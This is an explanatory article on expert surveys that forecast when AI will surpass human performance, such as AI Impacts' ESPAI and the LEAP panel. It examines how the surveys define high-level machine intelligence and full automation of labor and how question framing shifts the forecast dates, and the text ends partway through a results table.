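# Expert surveys on when AI will surpass human performance, and how to define their technical questions

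## What the surveys are and what they have reported

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) timelines, people who work on AI estimate when machines will match human performance, when they will exceed it, and what will follow. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest answers, combined into one forecast, give a 50% chance that by 2042 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The forecasts also draw attention well outside the field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

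### Why ask researchers

Forecasters can't use past frequencies to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, as insurers do for house fires, because there are no past cases to count. Trends in computing power or test scores help, but someone still has to judge how far along the trend human performance lies, and the people who build the systems are an obvious choice. Their opinions are also worth knowing even if they turn out to be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats surveys chiefly as a way to see how beliefs vary within the field and change over time.

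Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who wrote up the 2023 round of ESPAI, caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Someone can understand why a training method works and have no special skill at judging whether an event twenty years away has a 10% or a 40% chance of happening. Practice does little to help, because forecasters get feedback on a twenty-year forecast only once, after twenty years.

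People keep asking when AI will surpass human performance because the date determines how long governments, companies and developers have to prepare, and because it affects forecasts on other subjects. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be roughly 52% higher if AI capabilities progress rapidly than if they progress slowly.

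### Reading a forecast over years

Respondents in these surveys usually spread their belief over many years rather than naming one, so a forecast is naturally written as a curve. F(*t*) is the probability that the event has happened by the end of year *t*. F never falls as *t* increases, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It need not reach 100%, because a respondent may think the event will never happen.

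Suppose a researcher, answering in 2025, gives a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. (The numbers are invented.) These answers give three points on the curve. The probability rises 40 percentage points in the 15 years between the first two points, then takes 45 years to rise another 40, so the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The last 10% covers every date after 2090 and "never". To get a figure for any other year, an analyst has to draw a line through the points. A straight line from 2030 to 2045 gives 26% by 2036, and a smooth curve would give a slightly different figure.

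The median of this forecast is 2045, the 50% point. The researcher considers the event as likely to come after 2045 as before, and the chance that it falls in 2045 itself is only a few per cent. Newspapers tend to print the median as the year in which the researcher "expects" the event, which is misleading. An arrival in 2035 or 2070 would not prove the forecast wrong, since the curve includes a real chance of arrival that early or that late. In this literature, "median" can also mean the middle answer when many respondents' answers are put in order, and reports do not always make clear which meaning applies.

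A single year leaves out much of a forecast. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast for HLMI that Grace and colleagues published reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. So researchers as a group saw a one in ten chance that something most people would call science fiction would happen within about four years of the survey.

### The surveys in order

The early polls were small. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 answers at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050. It is hard to generalize from either poll to the whole field, because most people who travel to a conference on human-level AI already think the subject is worth their time.

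For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI and the members of the Greek AI association, and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave a date between 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Respondents expected superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans across most or all fields, less than 30 years after that. ESPAI also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defines it differently, so the two surveys' dates do not belong in one series.

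The first ESPAI round, in 2016, changed how respondents were chosen. AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to everyone who had published a paper the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Publication is a crude test of expertise, but it doesn't depend on whether a researcher is interested in human-level AI, and other teams could reuse it. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did so in 2019. Some of their 524 respondents had also taken part in 2016. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as the 2016 result.

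AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, then expanded it from two venues to six in 2023, which largely explains the increase in respondents. The 2024 round used the same six venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of that round, describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. A later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers was larger than both, but its organisers mainly wanted to know about attitudes rather than dates.

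The newest of the main efforts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions. LEAP puts new questions to a standing panel in repeated waves. The panel includes both experts and superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions. ESPAI draws a largely new set of respondents in each round, so its results can shift because people changed their minds or because different people answered. LEAP can track how the same people revise their forecasts, an advantage that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* highlights. LEAP also differs from a Delphi study, an older technique in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds until they approach a consensus. The same review cites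 a count of 13 Delphi studies on AI futures between 2014 and 2024.

| Survey | Answers collected | Who was eligible | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | Attendees of a machine-intelligence conference | 35 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four expert groups | 170 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 |
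| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences, some of them from the 2016 round | 524 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 |
| LEAP | From 2025, in waves | Invited computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists | 339 experts at launch, plus superforecasters |

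Most of LEAP's questions are narrower than "when will machines do everything". For example, experts forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the general public forecast 10%. LEAP also asks broad questions, which cause more problems. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A commenter who had read the full report objected that this summary seriously misreported the answers.

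### The headline series

ESPAI is the only long series of comparable dates because AI Impacts has kept the HLMI question in every round. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI has changed as follows.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059, and people still cite that number. In the later paper, Grace and colleagues put the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies a 2022 date of 2060, an unimportant difference of one year.

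For six years the forecast date barely moved. The distance to it shrank from 45 years to 38 because time passed, and the 2019 result of Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the 2022 responses had been collected, and GPT-4 the following March, so the most natural explanation is that researchers revised their forecasts after seeing what the new language models could do. But AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six in 2023, and the published dates alone are not enough to separate the two causes. The date moved another five years earlier in 2024, a change that is easier to interpret because the list of venues stayed the same.

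A sceptic could attribute the recent move towards earlier dates to habit. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2014 that people who predict AGI have tended, whatever the decade, to place it some 15 to 25 years ahead. The last two ESPAI rounds, at 24 and 18 years, fall within that range, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the move reflects evidence or the old habit. The earlier rounds count against habit, because researchers who always said "about twenty years" would have said so in 2016 and 2022, when the figures were 45 and 38. Later rounds should help to settle the question. If the forecasts reflect habit, they will stay about twenty years ahead and the predicted date will move later as time passes, whereas updating on fast progress would bring the date closer still.

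### How old the latest answers are

AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in October 2026 that the answers were collected in December 2024, 21 months before publication. Such a delay matters more here than in most fields because AI has advanced quickly since then. When the respondents answered, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it replies, had been available for about three months. By July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were scoring at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

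*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025 for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, were also too low. This is one writer's scoring of short-range forecasts, made by different people from those in the ESPAI sample. If AI researchers in general also underestimated near-term progress, they would probably give a date earlier than 2042 today, but that is a guess until AI Impacts or someone else asks them. Until then, 2042 is best quoted as researchers' view at the end of 2024.

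### The choices behind a date

Even a date from a new survey would depend on choices the organisers make before and after anyone answers. They choose which event to ask about. In the 2024 round, the combined answers put the point at which machines could take over every occupation 56 years later than HLMI, although the two would sound nearly the same to most readers. The organisers also choose whether to name a year and ask for a probability or name a probability and ask for a year. They choose the respondents, who may be conference-goers with an interest in AGI, researchers who have published machine-learning papers, or a mixed panel that includes economists and superforecasters. Once the replies are in, they choose a rule for turning 1,580 different sets of answers into one curve with one year at its midpoint.

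## How surveys define performance better than a human's

Under AI Impacts' full wording, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) prints this wording with instructions to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They have to interpret almost every phrase of the definition before giving a date.

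### HLMI, phrase by phrase

"Unaided" excludes teams of people and machines. If a radiologist with an AI tool reads scans better than a radiologist alone, that doesn't count towards HLMI, because the machine has to outperform people by itself. Careful readers can still disagree about what counts as aid, since people have to tell the machine what they want and may have to replace its worn parts.

The plural "machines" matters more, because it could refer to one system that does everything or to thousands of separate products, such as one for tax returns and another for hip replacements, that together cover all work. A researcher who expects narrow tools to improve quickly and general-purpose AI to take much longer would give very different dates for the two readings. The glossary in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shortens the definition to "AI that can, unaided,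 accomplish every task", which sounds more like a single system than the wording respondents saw.

"Every task" sets the share of work at 100%, so a single task that people still do better is enough to delay HLMI. The organisers almost certainly mean to include physical work, because the same survey's 39 narrower tasks include folding laundry and wiring a house, and Grace and colleagues' chart of results labels HLMI "all human tasks". But each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, and the words "machine intelligence" suggest software, so some respondents may have considered only mental work. They would probably give earlier dates, because they wouldn't have to allow time for progress in robotics. The phrase also doesn't specify a date for the tasks, so respondents have to decide for themselves whether machines must also beat people at work that doesn't exist now but may by 2045.

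The phrase "better and more cheaply" requires a machine to beat humans on both quality and cost. *Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014), a page on what the term could mean, gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. That isn't HLMI, because it costs too much. Its other example is machines that put every hairdresser out of work by offering very cheap but slightly worse haircuts. Those aren't HLMI either, because the haircuts are worse.

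AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* argues that a machine that replicates human thinking at any cost could plausibly come years before one that does so at a human's price, though people often imagine the two arriving together. Suppose a job takes a person an hour and costs $30 in wages, and a machine does it better using $40 of computing. The machine fails the human-cost test. If the price of computing then halves, the same machine passes at $20, but it still fails in a country where an hour's work costs $10. The definition doesn't specify whose wages to use, or whether the machine's price includes a share of its development cost.

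"Human workers" implies people who do the task for a living, so a machine has to beat surgeons at surgery. That could mean the average surgeon or the best one. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* treats this ambiguity as a core problem with the idea of human-level AI, because people differ so much in how well they do any given kind of mental work. The choice can change the date when AI counts as better than humans by decades. Chess programs beat ordinary club players long before one beat the world champion in 1997.

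The instruction about jury members tells respondents to ignore any advantage a person has simply by being human. It applies to aspects of tasks, not whole tasks, so a waiter's carrying plates and remembering orders still count, but the pleasure some diners take in being served by a human does not. It is much harder to decide whether being human is intrinsically an advantage in comforting a dying patient than in serving on a jury, and expertise in machine learning doesn't help. Respondents who make many such exceptions are forecasting an easier milestone than those who make few.

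The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" means that respondents should leave out regulators, trade unions, customers' habits and the time it takes to replace equipment. It is less clear whether the machines must already exist or only be possible to build. For the 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues define "feasible" as something one of the best-resourced labs could implement within a year if it chose to. They give no such definition for HLMI, so one respondent might date it from the first working machines and another from when a lab could build them. AI Impacts describes the question as being about HLMI "existing", which favours the first reading. Respondents judging feasibility also have to guess the price of machines that nobody has mass-produced, and the first robot plumber would cost far more than the hundred-thousandth.

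The last condition, that science continues undisrupted, makes the answer a conditional probability. Write N for "no major disruption". The chance that most readers want is

P(HLMI) = P(HLMI | N) × P(N) + P(HLMI | not N) × P(not N),

and the survey reports only P(HLMI | N). Take a date with a 50% chance of HLMI given N, and suppose there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would cut this to 20%. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 47%. (The 10% and 20% are invented.) The correction is small unless disruption is likely, but respondents may disagree about what disruption is. A war that destroys the chip factories presumably qualifies. A treaty that halts AI research might or might not. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 question, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, had a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and under that wording a treaty would clearly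 be part of what respondents had to forecast.

### Full automation of labor

AI Impacts asked other respondents a second version of the question, about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The instructions about intrinsic human advantages and feasibility are the same as for HLMI. Most of the same uncertainties also remain, including whose wages to use in the cost comparison, which workers to compare machines with, and how much help a machine can have and still count as unaided.

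The units also differ, since an occupation is a set of tasks plus whatever connects them. A plumber finds the leak, decides whether to repair or replace the pipe, explains the price and does the work, often in a cramped and unfamiliar space. If a "task" is as small as soldering a joint, machines could outperform people at every task and still be unable to do the job. If a task can be as large as "fix this customer's heating", automating every task is nearly the same as automating the occupation. AI Impacts' definition of FAOL switches between the two units, requiring that for any occupation machines "could be built" to do "the task" better and more cheaply than people.

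"Could be built" makes clear, more explicitly than anything in the HLMI wording, that the machines need not exist yet, so on this point FAOL is easier to reach. But FAOL lacks HLMI's assumption that science continues, so respondents who worry about war or collapse should account for those risks in their forecasts. Respondents also answered the FAOL question only after forecasting when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and naming one they thought would be among the last.

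Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after, as Grace and colleagues point out, yet respondents place it decades later. The definitions are also easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of this literature, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, contrary to the survey's instruction to think about feasibility. Elsewhere it pairs AI Impacts' dates with Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. Respondents may misread the definitions too, since they spend only about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey.

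### Two looser definitions

Müller and Bostrom wrote their own definition of "high-level machine intelligence" for their 2012–13 survey. The machine has to be able to do most human professions, and to do them no worse than "a typical human" would. They based the definition on behaviour because experts don't agree on what intelligence is or whether it can be measured on one scale. They also avoided established terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps.

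The wording still caused problems. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, though they eventually gave Müller and Bostrom an answer. The objection is fair, because a typical human cannot perform surgery, so a literal reader would let almost any surgical robot pass. Most respondents probably understood "a typical surgeon". Müller and Bostrom also had doubts about "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. If a few very large occupations, such as driving, cleaning and shop work, employ more than half of a country's workers, a machine that could do only those jobs would pass on the second reading but fall far short on the first.

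*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) removes several of these doubts in its definition of "human-level machine intelligence", which newly recruited respondents received in 2019. Machines must be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks", meaning more than 90% of the economically relevant ones, and must do each "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". "Collectively" means that no single system has to do them all. The economically relevant tasks are those in O*NET, a widely used dataset of the tasks that current occupations require, so they include manual work. Fixing the year keeps the human standard from rising as workers get better tools.

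Zhang and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans", again with jury service as the example. This excludes whole tasks, and does so because of rules and customs as well as any advantage in being human. If the law allows only a doctor to sign a prescription, that task is excluded, whereas under AI Impacts' wording a machine probably still has to be better at it. It also remains unclear how to count the 90%. If every task counts equally, one that takes five minutes a month weighs as much as one that fills the working day.

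| Definition | Share of work | Human comparator | Cost | Possible or deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human, whom the machine need only match | Not mentioned | Must exist, need not be in use |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task | "Human workers", level not stated | Lower than the workers' | Feasible, need not be in use |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Every occupation | "Human workers", level not stated | Lower than the workers' | "Could be built" |
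| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | More than 90% of listed tasks | The median person paid for the task in 2019 | Not mentioned | Must exist, need not be in use |

None of the four definitions requires anyone to deploy the machines, and none explicitly sets the best human as the standard, although a strict reader could take "human workers" to include the best ones. Some forecasters outside the surveys do use that standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which requires a system to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

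When a task is narrow, survey organisers can specify exactly which humans the AI must match or beat. In Zhang and colleagues' milestone questions, a laundry-folding robot has to match the median clothing-store employee, and a program playing the video game Angry Birds has to beat the best human players. For a hacking contest, they specified that the human team must not make substantial use of AI tools. An early survey suggests how much the required level of performance can affect forecasts. In 2009, Baum and the Goertzels questioned 21 conference-goers, who gave 2030 as the 50% date for passing a third-grade school exam (taken by nine-year-olds) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The 15-year difference is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and the two tests are so different.

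### A system that cannot do plumbing

Suppose a company unveils a system that does 95% of the tasks in O*NET better and more cheaply than the median paid worker, but cannot do plumbing.

Machines meet Zhang and colleagues' definition if they outperform the specified human comparator on more than 90% of tasks. They can meet it without being able to do plumbing or other tasks that are hard for machines, as long as those tasks fall within the remaining 10%.

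Whether a system that can do 95% of tasks meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on which 5% it can't do. If those tasks all belong to plumbing and a few similar trades, the system can do nearly every other profession in full and easily meets it. But if they are scattered at random and each profession consists of 20 tasks, the system can do all 20 in only about 36% of professions (0.95 to the power of 20), which isn't "most".

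The system isn't HLMI in AI Impacts' sense, because plumbing is a task and people are still better at it. A respondent might disagree if they think only of mental work, or if they take "feasibility" broadly and ask whether some other machine, not yet built, could do the plumbing. Respondents have to consider that second question for FAOL, because its definition says "could be built." Plumber is an occupation, so FAOL has not arrived if nobody could build a robot plumber, but the failure of this one system doesn't prove that nobody could. Even if machines could do the plumbing, a reader who takes "human workers" to mean the best ones would require them to do more than outperform the median worker.

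TED-AI gives yet another result. Plumbing hardly matters there, since the definition covers only cognitive tasks, but beating the median worker is not enough.

If the same system cost three times as much as the people it competes with, it would still meet Zhang and colleagues' definition and Müller and Bostrom's. It would fail both of AI Impacts' definitions in every kind of work, not just plumbing.

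### Why the dates don't form one series

Differences in wording between surveys could produce an apparent trend even if a researcher's views never changed. For example, a researcher might expect machines to manage most professions by 2040, 90% of tasks by 2050 and every task by 2065. This researcher would answer 2040 to Müller and Bostrom's question in 2012, 2050 to Zhang and colleagues' in 2019 and 2065 to AI Impacts' in 2022. The forecast would seem to move 25 years later in the space of a decade.

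Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys going back to 1972 and observed that since 2016 the forecasts had moved further into the future, with most of the dates falling between 2040 and 2070. They add in a footnote that the definitions varied. The first ESPAI round introduced the "every task" wording in 2016, so some of the shift could come from a harder question rather than from researchers expecting slower progress.

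The surveys before 2016 are just as hard to compare. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants answered "never" when asked when machines would simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. In Müller and Bostrom's survey six years later, only about 4% answered "never" when asked when there would be an even chance of HLMI. Carrying out most professions, as HLMI requires, is a much lower bar than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, and the surveys polled different people, so the difference doesn't show that the field lost its doubts.

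Zhang and colleagues used two definitions in the 2019 survey, which makes it possible to estimate how much the definition affects forecasts. New respondents got the 90% definition and gave a 50% date of 2060. People recontacted from the 2016 survey got AI Impacts' original, stricter wording, and the 49 whose answers could be matched gave 2076. The definition may not account for all 16 years of the difference, because in 2016 those same 49 people had given 2062, four years later than the full sample's 2058. (Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2058 figure by their own method, so it differs slightly from the published 2061.) Subtracting the four years leaves about 12 as the effect of the stricter wording. This estimate is very rough, because the recontacted group was so small that even its own move from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

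It is still enough to weaken the usual reading of the 2019 result, that opinion had barely changed since 2016. Zhang and colleagues drew the 2016 and 2019 curves on one chart and found no significant difference between them, but the 2019 curve is for an easier event. The match could mean that respondents ignored the difference in definitions and opinion was stable, or that the easier definition made forecasts a decade earlier and hid a shift towards later arrival. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cites the changed definitions, among other rewording, as a reason why much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own.

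An analyst also cannot make the series consistent by adding a fixed number of years to the dates from looser definitions. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, so a correction based on the 2022 gap would have been off by 35 years in 2023.

### Whether the fine print matters

There is a good argument that the precision of these definitions is misplaced. AI Impacts makes part of this argument with the example of a waiter. If AI could not fully compete for the job only because a few customers prefer human waiters, almost nothing important would be different, so a definition that requires every economically useful skill sets "too high a bar for what we are intuitively interested in". On the same page, AI Impacts points out that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would be far better than them at many,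 and warns that the effects people predict from human-level AI may arrive before any system strictly meets the definition. On this view, respondents who skim the definition and give a date for AI that can do more or less what people do have answered the question that matters, whether or not they imagine it doing plumbing.

Some evidence is consistent with respondents dating the same rough picture of AI and ignoring the percentages in the definitions. Zhang and colleagues asked how good or bad human-level or high-level AI would be for humanity, on a scale from −2 to 2. People who saw the 90% definition averaged 0.63 and people who saw AI Impacts' definition averaged 0.48, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The nearly identical dates from 2016 and 2019 also fit this explanation.

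The FAOL dates are the main evidence against the idea that respondents answer from one general picture of AI overtaking people, whatever the wording. If they did, they should give similar dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations", and they don't. The most likely explanation is that respondents do answer from a picture, but the wording and the surrounding questions affect which one they form. A loosely read definition is then good enough for a rough idea of when researchers expect AI to do most of what people do, but not for comparing two surveys whose wording differs.

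Loose reading does less damage to comparisons between rounds of the same survey, provided that respondents read loosely in the same way each time. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical for this reason. It also asks trial respondents to think aloud as they interpret the questions, which can expose a misreading before the survey goes out. But changing the wording to correct a misreading can make the results less comparable. Adding "the median worker" to the HLMI definition, for example, would remove a real ambiguity, but the next survey's forecasts would no longer be comparable with those from 2016 to 2024.

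## How the form of a question changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so it can measure how much the wording affects their answers. Two large random groups of researchers start with nearly the same mix of opinions. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Comparing separate surveys can't isolate the effect of wording, because the respondents and the year also differ.

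When two versions of a question differ in several ways, though, random assignment doesn't show which difference changed the answers. The HLMI and FAOL questions have this problem, which is the main reason nobody has explained the gap between their forecast dates.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

In the 2023 round, 1,714 usable answers to the HLMI question gave a 50% date of 2047, and 774 answers to the FAOL question gave 2116. The gap has appeared in every round. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier ones come from Grace and colleagues, who give the 2016 FAOL date as both 2138 and 2136.

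| Round | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The FAOL date varies much more than the HLMI date, partly because fewer people answered the FAOL question (97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022). It also lies far beyond the years that AI Impacts named in the survey. Half of the FAOL respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so for most of them a 50% date comes from extending a fitted curve.

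The gap doesn't depend on curve-fitting, because it also appears in the raw 2023 answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets these out question by question. The median answer for the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, while the median for FAOL over the same period was 2%.

Adamczewski found that reports of the survey have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so readers seldom learn that the two dates differ. A government that has heard only the HLMI date, 2047, would probably plan differently if it had heard only the FAOL date, 2116.

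### Why the gap is backwards

If anything, the gap should run the other way. Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines can presumably do every occupation too, and FAOL has arrived. In the notation used for forecasts over years,

F_FAOL(*t*) ≥ F_HLMI(*t*) for every year *t*,

which means that the FAOL date should be the same as the HLMI date or earlier. It could be earlier because some tasks, such as bringing up one's own children, belong to no paid occupation and count only towards HLMI.

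FAOL could come later if respondents think of tasks as small pieces of work that someone would still have to combine into a job, but it is hard to see how that could take 69 years. Machines would already outperform people at every piece of engineering and research, including research into how to combine the pieces. Nobody answered both questions, so no respondent defended the 69-year gap, which comes from comparing the two groups' answers.

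*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the gap among the "significant framing effects" in expert surveys. Grace and colleagues are more careful, calling it a framing effect only to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If respondents pictured two different events, both groups' forecasts may have been sensible.

### What could explain it

People may think of mental work when they read "task" and of physical work as well when they read "occupation". FAOL would then come later because it would require better robots.

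The rest of the survey gives this explanation little support. Respondents named occupations they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these are mostly desk jobs. Respondents also expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and wire a house before HLMI. If robotics were the main obstacle, they should have named plumbers and carers instead.

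A better explanation is that "task" suggests something narrow with a clear end, while "occupation" suggests judgement, responsibility and deciding what to do next. The forecasts for AI research fit this well. One of the 39 narrower tasks is to run a machine-learning study from a one-sentence question and write it up well enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. Respondents placed this task before HLMI and the occupation of AI researcher after it, although producing such papers is a large part of the job. The two milestones do differ, since a researcher also chooses the questions and supervises students. Still, respondents seem to think an occupation involves much that no list of tasks would include.

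The questions that came before FAOL may also matter. Respondents had just estimated automation dates for four occupations and then for the job they expected to be automated last. Someone who has answered "90 years" for that last job can't give an earlier date for full automation without contradicting that answer. HLMI respondents had no such earlier answer to stay consistent with, so they could give a date for "every task" without considering which task would be hardest.

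Changes between rounds are consistent with this. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who had to name a year, averaging them after dropping the most extreme. The forecast for the last job moved about 32 years earlier, and the forecast for FAOL about 38. Forecasts for truck drivers hardly moved, while those for retail salespeople moved about three years and those for surgeons about six. The FAOL and last-job forecasts therefore shifted by roughly similar amounts, although the estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the last job's shift runs from 5 to 59 years). Respondents who were being logical would produce the same pattern, because full automation by definition arrives when the last job is automated.

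The earlier questions could improve the FAOL answers in one way and worsen them in another. Both definitions are about the hardest case, but only the FAOL respondents had to think about it, so 2116 may be the more considered forecast, and 2047 may come from people who pictured a typical task. However, thinking about one very hard job also draws attention to the obstacles, and perhaps away from how much faster research might go once machines do most of it.

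Respondents expected the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to be automated after HLMI arrived, and they gave those forecasts before they were asked about the last job or FAOL. Naming a last job therefore can't fully explain their late FAOL forecasts.

### The missing assumption about disruption

Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question doesn't ask respondents to assume that science continues without disruption, which could also make its dates later. The raw answers allow a rough check of how much disruption respondents would have to expect for this to explain the later dates.

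Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that a major disruption rules it out for the period in question. With N again standing for "no major disruption",

P(FAOL by year 20) = P(HLMI by year 20 | N) × P(N).

Adamczewski reports an average chance of 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI. Dividing the first by the second gives a P(N) of about 35%, which implies a 65% chance of a disruption severe enough to stop the automation of work. The ten-year answers (6.0% and 18.3%) imply about 67%. If disruption only made automation less likely, the probability of disruption would have to be even higher.

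Few researchers can believe that a catastrophe on this scale is twice as likely to happen as not within ten years. If they did, they would probably not have expected machines to replace truck drivers and shop assistants within a couple of decades, since the questions about those jobs also left out the assumption. The missing assumption might explain a few years of the gap, but not decades.

### Experiments that would settle it

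All of these explanations would be easy to test. The organisers could test the effect of the assumption by showing it to half of the FAOL respondents. They could test the effect of the earlier questions by putting the FAOL question first for a random half, or by asking some HLMI respondents to name the last task that machines will master. To test the wording, they could swap "task" for "occupation" and change nothing else.

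One survey could do all of this. Two wordings, with or without the earlier questions, and with or without the assumption, make eight versions. The 2,488 answers to the two questions in 2023 would have given about 311 per version, more than the whole FAOL sample of 2022. But only some of the respondents would get the original versions, so the long-running series would be based on fewer answers.

AI Impacts has reported no such experiment. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio, the organisers still could not explain it after the 2024 round. The published data may already contain some evidence. Each respondent estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random. If examples shape what people understand by "every task", respondents who got hard tasks before the HLMI question should have given later HLMI dates than those who got easy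 ones.

Until someone runs these tests, the most likely explanation combines two causes. People seem to take "task" more narrowly than the organisers intended, and the FAOL respondents had just thought about the hardest jobs they could imagine.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varies how respondents express their forecast. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that the event will have happened within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to each format and kept them in it for the whole survey to avoid confusing them.

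This is a cleaner experiment than the comparison of HLMI with FAOL, because the event and its definition stay exactly the same. Only the number that the respondent has to supply changes. The median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them, were:

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within the years named |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
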